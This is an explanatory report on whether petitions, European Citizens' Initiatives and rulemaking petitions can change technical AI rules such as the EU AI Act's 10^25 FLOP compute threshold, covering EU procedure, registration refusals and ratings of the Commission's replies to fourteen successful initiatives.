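# Can petitions and citizens' initiatives change technical AI regulation?

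## Petitions, initiatives and the layers of technical rules

Petitions and citizens' initiatives let people who hold no public office ask for a change in the law or, in some places, make one by popular vote. Technical regulation is difficult to change this way. A technical rule is a binding requirement whose content depends on expert measurement, such as a limit, threshold, test or design standard. Examples include the maximum amount of lead in drinking water and the amount of computation that brings an AI model under stricter legal duties. If a million people think that computation threshold is wrong, what can they do?

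The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs. Such a model counts as carrying "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 2026.

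People can object to that compute threshold from opposite sides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold is static while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so it covers more models each year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that more efficient algorithms can be a reason to raise it. Someone who fears what small, efficient models can do would want to lower it. A petition that only called the threshold wrong would settle very little, even with a million signatures. The signatories would have to agree on whether to raise or lower it, then find out who has the power to change it.

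### Who can change which rule

The statute is only the top layer of the technical rules. In the EU, the Commission, its executive, proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it. This takes years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the final text came out in July 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

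Below the statute comes the delegated act, by which the Commission itself changes details of a law or its annexes under a power that the law gives it. The statute has to fix the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. As EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, sets out, a delegated act may not touch the essential elements of the statute or deal with an individual case. Parliament and Council get two months to object, extendible once. The Council of the EU's *Delegated and implementing acts* gives the votes they need: a qualified majority in the Council, or a majority of all its members in the Parliament. If neither objects, the act takes effect. The 10^25 figure is open to change in this way. Legislators printed it in the statute, but they also told the Commission to amend it by delegated act "when necessary". (The Commission can also pass implementing acts, which make countries apply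 a law uniformly and cannot change the law itself, as the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* explains.)

Guidance is even easier to change, because the Commission can revise it without anyone else's vote. Its July 2025 guidelines explain how a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Guidance can also set numerical thresholds that are not in the statute. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported one from the Commission's AI Office, under which a business that uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify someone else's model would itself count as the provider of a systemic-risk model.

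The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was part of the reason the legislature postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026. Until standards for general-purpose models exist, the Commission points companies to the code of practice, which cannot give them the same presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested those standards, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

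American law has the same layers under other names. Congress passes a statute, an agency issues regulations under it, and the agency explains in guidance documents how it interprets them.

Legislators leave technical details to lower-level rules because measurement methods change faster than parliaments can pass laws. KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, says in *Use of delegated acts in European legislation* that such acts usually serve to adapt rules to technical and scientific progress. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes the same case for AI, which it describes as poorly understood and rapidly evolving. But this leaves the numbers to officials and committee members whom few signatories could name and who answer to voters only indirectly.

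A campaign can also win a change in one layer of rules and have it fail because of another. For example, it could get a compute threshold cut to a tenth of its current level, but companies would still report their own compute use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing compute regime has an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. Regulators also cannot be sure of catching a developer who stays under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs.

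### Four ways to ask

What citizens can get depends on who has to respond to them, and on whether anyone then has to act.

| Mechanism | Who must respond | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Often nobody; some parliaments and public bodies promise an answer | No |
| Agenda-setting initiative | The body that receives it, usually after a set number of signatures | No |
| Ballot initiative, or referendum on a law | The voters | Yes, once the voters have decided |
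| Petition for rulemaking | The regulator, with reasons | No, though a court can reject a bad refusal |

The plain petition is the oldest and weakest of these. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government but leaves open whether the government has to reply. The legal scholar William Luneburg, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking*, called this right "little more than the right to make a clamor". Some historians of the clause disagree and think the founders intended a duty to answer, though even that would not require the government to change anything.

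The Direct Democracy Navigator's *Agenda Initiative* describes an agenda-setting initiative as an instrument that makes a parliament discuss an issue but does not lead to a popular vote, which is why some scholars do not call it direct democracy. The EU's version, the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), goes to the Commission. A million citizens from at least seven member states can ask the Commission to propose a legal act, provided that it has first registered the request as legally admissible. The Commission must then meet the organisers and explain publicly what it will do and why. Brandt (2026), in *From Petition to Policy*, describes this as a right to be heard without a right to legislation, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2019. *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), counts 127 registered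 initiatives, of which only 12 had received a reply and two had led to concrete changes in EU law.

With a ballot initiative, citizens write the law and voters pass it, but legislatures often keep some control. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, the legislature in some places can put a rival text on the same ballot, amend the measure afterwards, or draft the actual law that the vote calls for. The last power matters a good deal for technical rules, because whoever drafts the law sets the numbers. A referendum on a law gives voters less power because they can only keep or reject what the legislature has passed. They can strike out a threshold but cannot write a new one. Neither procedure exists at the EU or US federal level. Where a state or city has them, higher law can still override the result, which lawyers call pre-emption.

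The petition for rulemaking is the least known of the four and the best suited to technical rules. Since 1946, the US Administrative Procedure Act has let any "interested person" ask a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and the right extends to guidance documents. The agency must consider the request, answer within a reasonable time and give reasons if it refuses. The number of signatures has no legal weight, so one good letter with data and draft wording creates the same obligations as a petition with a million names.

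Courts can review an agency's refusal, and sometimes this makes a petition effective. In 1999 a group of petitioners asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles, and in 2003 the agency refused. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the agency's reasons were invalid and that it had to decide the question on the merits or properly explain why it could not. The ruling came eight years after the petition and did not itself require the agency to regulate.

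The Congressional Research Service also notes that an agency can use only the powers Congress has given it. If no agency has power over AI training, no agency can grant a petition about it. A successful petition only opens the ordinary procedure, with a draft rule and public comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014) reports that most petitions come from "sophisticated stakeholders" rather than the ordinary public, that replies can be slow, and that agency staff sometimes did not know their own procedures.

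A million people who object to the 10^25 threshold can petition the European Parliament or organise a European citizens' initiative, but they cannot vote on the threshold. In either case, the Commission decides whether to initiate a change.

### Rating what citizens get

The four mechanisms have very different outcomes, and a common scale allows comparison between them. The scale used here runs from 0 to 4 and compares what citizens asked for with what they received. In a hypothetical case, organisers start an ECI to lower the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, so that more models fall under the duties.

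| Outcome level | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No formal answer | The organisers collect 900,000 signatures, and the Commission owes them no reply |
| 1 | An answer only | The Commission replies that 10^25 still reflects the state of the art |
| 2 | A non-binding measure | New guidelines invite developers of models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to report them voluntarily |
| 3 | A binding change on a related point | A delegated act adds a benchmark that catches some smaller models, and the number stays at 10^25 |
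| 4 | The demand itself made binding | A delegated act lowers the number to 10^24 |

Some cases fit the scale poorly. A promise counts as an answer, so it earns level 1 until something comes of it. In June 2021 the Commission told the organisers of End the Cage Age, an initiative against caged farming, that it would propose legislation by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, as Brandt records. Our organisers would also stay at level 1 if a binding change went in the wrong direction, such as a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26. The scale also ranks legal force rather than practical effect. A voluntary scheme that every large developer joins could matter more than a binding benchmark that applies to one model.

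### Did the campaign cause it?

A law passed after a campaign might have passed without it. Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with this problem for decades, and *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews their methods and recommends combining them. One method compares the outcome with what a group wanted. The outcome levels do the same and share the method's weakness, which is that other forces may have affected the outcome. A second method asks insiders who had influence, but this measures reputation, and everyone has reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. A third traces the decision step by step, but this becomes unreliable when part of the process happens behind closed doors, because missing evidence of influence can be mistaken for evidence that there was none.

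Dür raises another problem that the scale cannot solve. A group may put all its effort into preventing a worse outcome. If our invented campaign stopped the Commission from raising the threshold to 10^26, the text of the law would not change, and the campaign would look like a failure.

One workable way to check whether a citizens' campaign influenced a law is to ask what officials had already planned, who cites the campaign, and what changed in the text. The two initiatives that PISM credits with changing EU law are good test cases, and neither is a clear example of influence.

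Right2Water, which began in 2012, asked for guaranteed access to drinking water and sanitation in the EU, more EU action on the same right worldwide, and no liberalisation of water services. A revised Drinking Water Directive came into force in January 2021. *The New Drinking Water Directive*, by EurEau, the federation of European water suppliers, dates the Commission's thoughts of a revision to 2013 and credits the initiative with having "accelerated this process". Because 2013 is after the launch, it is unclear whether the idea of a revision came before the campaign. The Commission readily cites the campaign, and the follow-up list on the European Commission's *Water and sanitation are a human right* page includes a 2015 amendment on monitoring water quality, which was not among the organisers' three demands. An institution that wants to look responsive has good reason to credit a campaign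 generously, so a citation alone is weak evidence of influence.

The text of the new directive is better evidence. It obliges governments to improve access to water, especially for vulnerable groups, which does look like a result of the initiative. On the technical limits, EurEau thought the Commission's draft values were needlessly stricter than the World Health Organization's recommendations. It held 44 meetings with members of the European Parliament and their advisers, and says the final values are "much better aligned" with those recommendations. This is a lobby's account of its own success and should be treated as cautiously as the Commission's. Still, the directive's history suggests that citizens won a new duty on governments, while experts and the industry argued over the technical limits.

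The other case is the initiative to ban glyphosate, a weedkiller. The Commission refused the ban, but in April 2018 it proposed a law to make public the scientific studies behind pesticide approvals. *Reconsidering the General Food Law* (Laaninen, 2018) traces the proposal to both the initiative and a review of existing food law that the Commission had finished that January. The campaign very probably shaped the content, since the secrecy of industry studies was one of its complaints. It is much harder to say whether there would have been a new law without it. This case is level 3 on the scale.

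Brandt explains such successes by arguing that initiatives do well when they fit what the Commission already intends. This makes influence hard to prove, because the results of the most successful campaigns also have other plausible causes. More broadly, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviews articles from 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 and reports that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy affected policy. However, the studies did so little to ensure that their results would generalise that this finding may not hold for policy as a whole.

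The compute threshold would be hard to judge by this test. The AI Act already directs the Commission to update the number when technology requires it, so any change that followed a campaign would have an official explanation unrelated to citizens. Evidence of influence would have to be specific, such as a new figure that matched the organisers' and that the Commission's own experts had not suggested, or a benchmark that first appeared in the text of the initiative.

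## How a European Citizens' Initiative gets registered and reaches a million signatures

Organisers who wanted the EU to cut its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would have 1,100 characters, excluding spaces, to make their request. They could add an annex of up to 5,000 characters and a draft of the law they wanted. *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has governed the procedure since January 2020, sets these limits. It also sets who may propose an initiative, how long each step may take, and how many people in how many countries must sign.

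### The steps and their time limits

An initiative needs at least seven organisers, who must be EU citizens old enough to vote in European elections and live in seven different member states. Members of the European Parliament do not count towards the seven. The Commission publishes the organisers' names, and they are jointly liable for any damage caused by unlawful acts committed during the campaign, whether intentionally or through serious negligence. They can set up a legal entity to run the initiative, but only two groups had reported doing so by the time of the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023). Others mentioned the cost, the paperwork and the delay.

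Nobody may sign until the Commission has registered the initiative. After that the deadlines run as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on registration | Commission | 2 months from the request |
| Objection, if the Commission doubts its powers | Commission | 1 month from the request |
| Reply to the objection | Organisers | 2 months |
| Decision after that reply | Commission | 1 month |
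| Opening of the collection | Organisers | Within 6 months of registration, with 10 working days' notice |
| Collection of signatures | Organisers | 12 months at most |
| Delivery of signatures for checking | Organisers | 3 months from the end of collection |
| Verification | National authorities | 3 months from receipt |
| Submission to the Commission | Organisers | 3 months from the last national certificate |

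If everyone uses all the time allowed, organisers submit their initiative 29 months after requesting registration, or 31 months if the Commission first objects. The Commission then has about six months to reply, so the whole process can take three years without anyone missing a deadline. Organisers can go faster. The campaign for the EU to suspend its association agreement with Israel began collecting signatures in January 2026 and stopped early, on 15 July, with 1.3 million, according to citizens-initiative.eu's list *Ongoing ECIs*. The organisers submitted the verified initiative on 12 November, the European Commission reported.

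An initiative needs a million signatures in total and must also reach a national minimum in at least seven member states. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total membership, now 720. Malta has 6 seats, so its minimum is 4,320. Germany has 96, so its minimum is 69,120. The seven lowest minimums add up to only 38,880, so the other signatures, about 961,000, could legally all come from one country. Each signature counts toward the signer's country of nationality, wherever that person lives.

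National authorities then check the signatures, often on a random sample, so organisers need extra signatures to make up for the ones that fail. Stop Destroying Videogames reported 1.45 million signatures, of which about 1.29 million were valid, a loss of roughly 11 percent.

### What the Commission can refuse

The Commission must register an initiative if the group meets the formal conditions and the request passes a legal test. No part of the initiative may "manifestly" fall outside the Commission's powers to propose a legal act that implements the EU treaties. The initiative also may not be manifestly abusive, frivolous or vexatious, or manifestly contrary to EU values and fundamental rights. The word "manifestly" limits refusals to clear cases, and the Commission does not judge the merits at this stage. When the Commissioners agreed to register the initiative against glyphosate in January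 2017, they decided only on its legal admissibility (EU Reporter, *Commission registers 'Ban #Glyphosate' European Citizens' Initiative*, 2017). They refused the ban after the signatures were in. The registration still shows that a demand about a single chemical can pass the test, which makes it a useful precedent for technical rules.

Doubts about the Commission's powers have caused nearly all refusals. Since 2020, organisers facing such an objection have had what the European Law Blog (2024) calls a second chance. The Commission has to explain its objection, and the organisers can amend their text, insist on it or withdraw. If the main objectives are within the Commission's powers but other parts are not, the Commission registers only the parts that are, and the signature forms show only those. Suppose our organisers also wanted to oblige every school in the EU to teach AI safety. The EU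 has no power to harmonise school curricula, so the Commission would probably register only the threshold.

Partial registration began with a lawsuit. In early 2017 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to register Minority SafePack, an initiative on national and linguistic minorities, on a procedural ground. The Commission then registered the part it considered admissible (Karatzia 2017, *New Developments in the context of the European Citizens' Initiative*). Romania sued to undo the registration and lost in 2019 (Agence Europe, *European Commission may consider a citizens' initiative asking it to legislate*).

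On 22 July 2026 the Commission for the first time refused to register an initiative because it was contrary to EU values. The organisers of "Save Europe Act" wanted a moratorium on "non-Western" immigration and the "remigration", or removal, of several categories of migrants. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1922* (2026), the Commission reasoned that the moratorium would select people by ethnic and cultural origin, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids. The organisers had argued that "non-Western" referred only to migrants from outside the EU, and that the treaties oblige the EU to respect national identities. The Commission replied that the initiative targeted only people of particular origins, and that the treaties protect national identity only where it is consistent with EU values. It also found that all the initiative's objectives were based on the moratorium.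 The second chance and partial registration are available only when the doubt is about the Commission's powers, so the Commission refused the whole initiative.

The organisers have challenged the decision before the General Court, and the case, T-621/26, was pending in late September, as Remlinger (2026) reports in *Save Europe Act*. The judges may have to decide how obvious a conflict with EU values must be before the Commission can stop people from signing. The refusal may still help the campaign. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Remigration hits the EU's legal limits. And that may be the point*, the campaign's own text treats legal barriers as a way to mobilise supporters.

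A proposal for a compute threshold is unlikely to be refused as contrary to EU values, but a proposal for rules against future dangers could be refused as frivolous. On 15 September 2026 the Commission refused to register an initiative to prepare Europe for contact with extraterrestrials. Its *Commission Implementing Decision on the request for registration* (2026) called the request manifestly frivolous because there was no evidence that such contact was possible, and so "no rational basis" to prepare for it. Organisers who asked for rules against an AI capability that nobody has observed could meet the same objection. They would have a good answer, since the AI Act already regulates "systemic risk".

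### Can an initiative ask for a delegated act?

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, so it matters whether an initiative can request one. Under the Regulation, an initiative invites the Commission to submit "any appropriate proposal" on matters where citizens think a "legal act of the Union" is needed. The main judgment on the phrase "legal act of the Union" is the General Court of the European Union's *Michael Efler e.a. contre Commission européenne* (2017), case T-754/14.

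Efler and his fellow organisers ran Stop TTIP, a campaign against the EU's trade agreements with the United States (TTIP) and Canada (CETA). They wanted the Commission to ask the Council to cancel the negotiating mandate for TTIP and not to conclude CETA. The Commission refused registration in September 2014. It argued that a negotiating mandate was not a legal act because it was only preparatory and had effects only among the EU institutions and member states. It added that a decision not to sign an agreement would have no legal effect of its own.

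The General Court rejected both arguments. It held that the rules did not confine "legal act" to final measures with effects on third parties, and that the principle of democracy called for a broader reading. Citizens could try to stop an act before its adoption, as well as ask for the amendment or repeal of acts already in force. The judges also saw no threat to the balance between the institutions, because the Commission can still decline what a successful initiative asks for. Karatzia observes that they let this discretion influence the test for registration.

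The organisers won their case 32 months after the refusal. In the meantime, the Commission had proposed that the Council sign CETA, and the European Parliament had voted for it. The organisers had gathered about 3.3 million signatures outside the official procedure, so the Commission had no obligation to act on them. The Commission registered the initiative after the judgment, but by then the organisers no longer wanted to collect signatures.

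The judges did not address delegated or implementing acts. The organisers had relied on Articles 288 to 292 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which include both kinds, but the Court reached its broad reading without going through that list. The case for including them is fairly strong, because a delegated regulation binds companies directly and so is more plainly a legal act than a negotiating mandate is. The word "proposal" creates a difficulty, because the Commission adopts delegated and implementing acts itself, and asking it to adopt something is not quite the same as asking it to propose something. Yet the Regulation also requires the Commission to set out in its reply the action it will take, "including, where appropriate", proposals for legal acts, which leaves room for other kinds of action.

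The glyphosate case supports the same conclusion. The Commission approves pesticide substances by implementing regulation, yet it registered an initiative to ban glyphosate. The case does not settle the question, because a legislative act could also have imposed the ban.

The Commission can refuse to register an initiative that asks for the wrong kind of act. In September 2025 it refused one on the ethics of elected representatives because the organisers wanted a non-binding recommendation to member states and political parties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects ECI registration calling for initiatives on ethics* (2025).

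Our organisers could avoid the problem by asking the Commission to propose an amendment to the article of the AI Act that contains the threshold. The Commission can clearly propose such legislation, and it could still grant the wish by delegated act. People who want the threshold to stay where it is would have a harder text to write, because an initiative that only asked the Commission to leave it alone would be less certain to be registered. In Efler the organisers told the Court that they wanted the Commission to propose decisions against the agreements, not to refrain from making proposals.

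### How many get through

By early March 2026 the Commission had registered 127 initiatives and refused 24, according to PISM. Of those 127, 73 had failed to reach the required signatures or national minimums, and organisers had withdrawn 27. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's official dataset, *European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), lists 14 successful initiatives up to February, meaning those that cleared verification. (PISM's figure of 12 covers those with a Commission reply.) That leaves 13 still open or unresolved, and the success rate depends on which initiatives are included in the total.

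| Denominator, early March 2026 | Initiatives | Share that succeeded (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered or refused | 151 | 9% |
| Registered | 127 | 11% |
| Registered and finished | 114 | 12% |
| Registered, finished and not withdrawn | 87 | 16% |

The third row is the fairest, because open initiatives may still succeed. The last row makes the procedure look more successful than it is, because some organisers withdraw when they see that they will fail. Others withdraw to join forces with another campaign, as one campaign for bees did with another that later succeeded.

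The totals have since grown. The Brussels Times' *Citizens challenge EU to protect nature, tackle habitat fragmentation* (2026) reports 131 registrations by 19 May, and the Commission announced five more between July and early October, which makes 136. There have been 26 refusals, including the two described above, and the initiative on the agreement with Israel is the fifteenth to succeed.

Refusals used to be a much bigger obstacle. The Commission refused 20 of 51 requests in the first three years, from April 2012, and 2 of 19 in the next three (European Commission, 2018). From 2020 to 2023 it refused 1 of 40. A 2023 Commission factsheet partly attributes the fall to the new right to amend a request, but most of the fall came before that right existed. The Commission lost the Minority SafePack and Efler cases in 2017, late in the second period, and by then organisers had seen what it would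 reject, although 19 requests are too few to prove much.

### Why most signature drives fail

Organisers need an average of about 2,700 signatures a day to reach a million in twelve months, and most failed initiatives fell far short of that pace. The list on citizens-initiative.eu gives signature totals for 61 initiatives that closed short of a million. Half of them collected about 18,000 signatures or fewer, and 47 stayed below 100,000. Only End the Slaughter Age (844,650) and a campaign for origin labels on food (799,301) passed 400,000.

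Little research isolates why some initiatives reach a million signatures and others do not. Brandt, for instance, studied only successful initiatives, which can show how the Commission replies but not why others fell short. The official data are more useful here because they also cover failed initiatives, though they include only the funding that organisers declare.

More money does not reliably bring more signatures. Among the 14 successful initiatives, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics declared 2.2 million euros and Fur Free Europe 1.9 million, but half declared less than about 220,000. Five declared under 25,000 euros, and the campaign against conversion practices declared nothing. Good Clothes, Fair Pay had 730,516 euros, more than most of the successful initiatives, but collected only 216,100 signatures. A campaign for Europe's rural heritage declared 200,000 euros and collected 7,725 signatures,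 at about 26 euros each.

Declared funding omits much of the support a campaign receives. Organisers must name the groups that help them for free, but they do not have to state a value for help that is hard to price, such as a union's mailing list or a charity's volunteers. For example, 170 organisations supported End the Cage Age. Five of the 14 successful initiatives concern the treatment of animals, a cause with established charities in many countries. Few organisations have members who care about a training-compute threshold, so our organisers would have to build their support almost from nothing.

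Although the national minimums are small, the seven-country rule means a campaign needs people who can run it in several languages and deal with several national media. The Commission translates the initiative and its annex into all the official languages, and organisers translate everything else. PISM says the rule makes the process complicated, slow and costly. It also cites a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which 78 percent of respondents knew little or nothing about the ways to influence EU decisions directly, so organisers often have to explain the procedure before explaining their cause.

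Signing used to be harder, and in 2017 the European Commission called the collection process "complex and burdensome". Since 2020 it has run a free central website for signatures, and initiatives registered after 2022 must use it for online collection.

Signing an initiative still requires more personal data than signing an ordinary online petition. Eighteen member states ask for the number of an identity document or a personal identification number, while the other nine ask for an address and date of birth. According to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's figures for initiatives since 2020, excluding the successful ones, nine of the ten countries with the most signatures relative to population do not ask for an identity number. Italy is the exception. The countries differ in many other ways that may explain this pattern, and an initiative with strong support can still collect many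 signatures where the number is required. Hungary asks for it, yet its signatures for the 14 successful initiatives equal 16 percent of its population, the highest share in the EU.

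## What the Commission does with successful initiatives

Once organisers submit a million verified signatures, the Regulation published on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to put a notice in its public register and send the initiative to the Parliament, the Council, two advisory committees and the national parliaments. Within a month, the Commission must meet the organisers so that they can explain their aims in detail. Within three months, the Parliament must give them a public hearing. The Commission must attend, and the Parliament must balance the public and private interests represented, so opponents of the initiative can expect to speak too.

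The Commission must reply within six months of the notice. The reply is a communication, a public document that is not a law. It must give the Commission's legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, "if any", and its reasons. If the Commission plans to act, it must include a timeline and keep the public informed of its progress. The Regulation sets no penalty for missing the timeline. The Commission tends to use nearly all the time it has to reply. According to its own notices, it answered an initiative on regional funds one day before the deadline in September 2025, and one on abortion four days before the deadline in February 2026.

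After the hearing, the Parliament assesses the political support for the initiative. It can debate the initiative in plenary and, if the Commission declines to legislate, formally request a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (Franzoso, 2025, *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative*). The Commission can refuse that request too. In December 2020 the Parliament backed Minority SafePack, and a month later the Commission rejected all of the initiative's nine proposals. In December 2025 the Parliament called for an EU-supported funding mechanism in response to the abortion initiative My Voice, My Choice. The prime ministers of Denmark, Estonia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden also called on the Commission to act. According to The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that gives legal help to organisers, this was the first time heads of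 government had publicly backed an initiative. The Commission still declined to set up a new fund.

### The fourteen replies

By late November 2026 the Commission had answered 14 initiatives. The demands and reply dates below come from the Commission's list, and the ratings use the outcome levels from 0 to 4. Studies, conferences and scientific opinions only prepare a decision, so they count as level 1, as promises do. A non-binding measure counts as level 2 if the Commission has adopted it and it sets out what governments or companies should or may do. Each initiative gets the highest level that any of its demands reached, whether or not the campaign caused the change.

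| Initiative and reply | Demand | Signatures (millions) | Commission's reply | Result by late 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right2Water, March 2014 | A human right to water; no liberalisation of water services | 1.7 | No law on the right; promises on water quality and a consultation | 2020 directive obliges governments to improve access to drinking water | 3 |
| One of Us, May 2014 | No EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos | 1.7 | Refused, because existing rules suffice | No change; organisers lost in court | 1 |
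| Stop Vivisection, June 2015 | Repeal of the animal-testing directive; a ban on animal tests | 1.2 | Refused; promised stricter enforcement and support for alternatives | A scientific conference in 2016; no ban | 1 |
| Ban Glyphosate, December 2017 | A ban; publicly commissioned safety studies; pesticide reduction targets | 1.1 | Refused the ban and the targets; promised a transparency law | 2019 regulation makes safety studies public | 3 |
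| Minority SafePack, January 2021 | Nine measures for national and linguistic minorities | 1.1 | Refused all nine | No change; organisers lost in court | 1 |
| End the Cage Age, June 2021 | An end to caged farming | 1.4 | Promised a bill by the end of 2023 | No bill | 1 |
| Save Bees and Farmers, April 2023 | 80% less synthetic pesticide by 2030 and none by 2035; help for farmers | 1.1 | No new bill; pointed to two pending ones | One bill withdrawn; the other became the 2024 nature restoration law | 3 |
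| Stop Finning, July 2023 | An end to the trade in detached shark fins | 1.1 | Promised to assess a ban and track the trade | New customs codes; no bill | 3 |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics, July 2023 | A stronger ban on animal-tested cosmetics; a legislative plan to end animal testing | 1.2 | No bill; promised a roadmap | Roadmap presented in June 2026 | 2 |
| Fur Free Europe, December 2023 | A ban on fur farming and fur sales | 1.5 | Promised to decide by March 2026 | A scientific opinion; no ban | 1 |
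| Cohesion policy for regions, September 2025 | Equal access to EU funds for culturally distinct regions | Over 1 | Refused | No change | 1 |
| My Voice, My Choice, February 2026 | EU money for abortions for women who lack access | 1.1 | No new fund; governments may use an existing one | No further measure | 2 |
| Ban on conversion practices, May 2026 | An EU ban | 1.1 | Promised to recommend that governments ban them | Recommendation due in 2027 | 1 |
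| Stop Destroying Videogames, June 2026 | Games that stay playable after publishers end support | 1.3 | No bill; talks on a voluntary industry code | No binding change | 1 |

Four of the 14 initiatives called for changes to technical rules. The glyphosate and bee initiatives were about which pesticides farmers may use and how much, and the two on animal testing were about how companies must test chemicals for safety.

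| Outcome level | All 14 | The 4 on technical rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no formal answer | 0 | 0 |
| 1: an answer only | 8 | 1 |
| 2: a non-binding measure | 2 | 1 |
| 3: a binding change on a related point | 4 | 2 |
| 4: the demand itself made binding | 0 | 0 |

A wider definition of a technical rule would add End the Cage Age and Stop Destroying Videogames, which concern how producers design cages and software. Both are at level 1, so the technical group would have three initiatives at level 1, one at level 2 and two at level 3. The technical initiatives do no worse than the rest on this scale, though six cases are too few to say more. None of them won the ban, number or test method that its organisers wanted.

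Some of the ratings are debatable. My Voice, My Choice would drop to level 1 if telling governments they may use an existing fund counts as changing nothing. Stop Finning reaches level 3 only because customs codes bind importers, who must now declare shark fins in a way that lets authorities track them, though the trade itself remains legal. Save Bees and Farmers reaches level 3 through a law that the Commission had proposed before it replied to the initiative. If only statutes proposed after the Commission's reply counted, level 3 would include only Right2Water and the glyphosate initiative, the same two that PISM credits with changing EU law.

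Signatures beyond the first million do not seem to help. One of Us, Fur Free Europe and End the Cage Age are among the four largest initiatives and are all at level 1. Three of the four initiatives at level 3 had about 1.1 million signatures each.

### Brandt's three patterns

Brandt compared the ten initiatives the Commission had answered by September 2025 and describes three patterns in its responses. Under "policy alignment", fitting existing Commission plans helps some initiatives succeed. Under "constitutional and competence limits", the Commission refuses because the EU lacks the power to act or the matter is ethically divisive. Under "temporal deferral", the Commission orders assessments and consultations, which satisfies its duty to respond but postpones the decision.

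Right2Water, which campaigned against the liberalisation of water services, is one of Brandt's main examples of alignment. Brandt says that its demand coincided with concerns the Commission already had. During the campaign, the EU was negotiating a directive on concessions, the contracts by which public authorities hand a service over to a company, and in 2013 the negotiators excluded water from it. This was a binding gain on one of the organisers' demands, although it covered only one law and came before the Commission's reply. Public pressure explains the exclusion at least as well as alignment does, because taking a sector out of a law that opens markets is a retreat. Franzoso reports that 1.24 million of the signatures came from Germany, where a television satirist had promoted the initiative in January 2013. Germany also has more weight than any other country in Council votes, which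 may have helped.

The rest of the Right2Water case fits alignment better. In its reply, the Commission promised to enforce existing water-quality law, consult the public on the Drinking Water Directive, and compare the performance of water suppliers, but it did not propose a right to water. The consultation contributed to a February 2018 proposal for a new directive, which Parliament and Council adopted in December 2020, six years and nine months after the reply.

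Save Bees and Farmers shows the weakness of alignment, because its demands closely matched Commission policy. In 2020 the Commission had set a target of halving the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030, and it had a bill before the Parliament and Council to make such cuts binding. In April 2023 it told the organisers that new proposals were unnecessary because this bill and another on nature restoration were already pending. The nature restoration law passed in 2024 and includes a goal to reverse the decline of pollinators by 2030. But in February 2024, during widespread protests by farmers, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would withdraw the pesticide bill. Brandt classes this case as deferral, but the Commission relied on an existing policy and then abandoned it, rather than postponing a decision of its own. An initiative that depends on an existing policy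 can fail when that policy changes, and its organisers have no say in the change.

The category of competence limits is the least convincing of the three, because in each of Brandt's examples (One of Us, Stop Vivisection and Minority SafePack) the Commission's refusal was at least partly a choice. The Commission checks whether it has the power to act before it registers an initiative, so one that reaches a million signatures should rarely fail on that ground. It did cite a lack of powers for some of Minority SafePack's proposals, but for others it said that existing law was enough. It gave the same reason for refusing One of Us, although EU funding is plainly within the EU's powers. Stop Vivisection asked for the repeal of an EU directive, which the Commission could have proposed, but it refused because it disagreed with the organisers about the science.

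Stop Finning is a clear example of the Commission deferring action. In July 2023 the Commission said that it would assess the impact of ending the trade in detached fins. New customs codes followed in 2024. In August 2025 it told Euronews that it was still studying a possible ban (Soler, 2025, *With fewer than 10% answered*). The Good Lobby noted in March 2026 that there was still no proposal. In August 2026 its founder, the law professor Alemanno (2026), still listed the initiative among those waiting for promised action.

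Deferral also disadvantages organisers in a way that the outcome levels don't measure, because lobbying continues during the delay and organisers have no guaranteed part in it. According to a complaint by animal-welfare groups, the Commission held three closed-door workshops with the fur industry while it considered a fur ban, and ignored the groups' requests for meetings. *European Ombudsman takes Commission to task over fur farming initiative*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, expected the Commission to address the matter. The Regulation guarantees organisers one meeting and one hearing, both before the Commission's reply, and afterwards they have to ask for access like anyone else.

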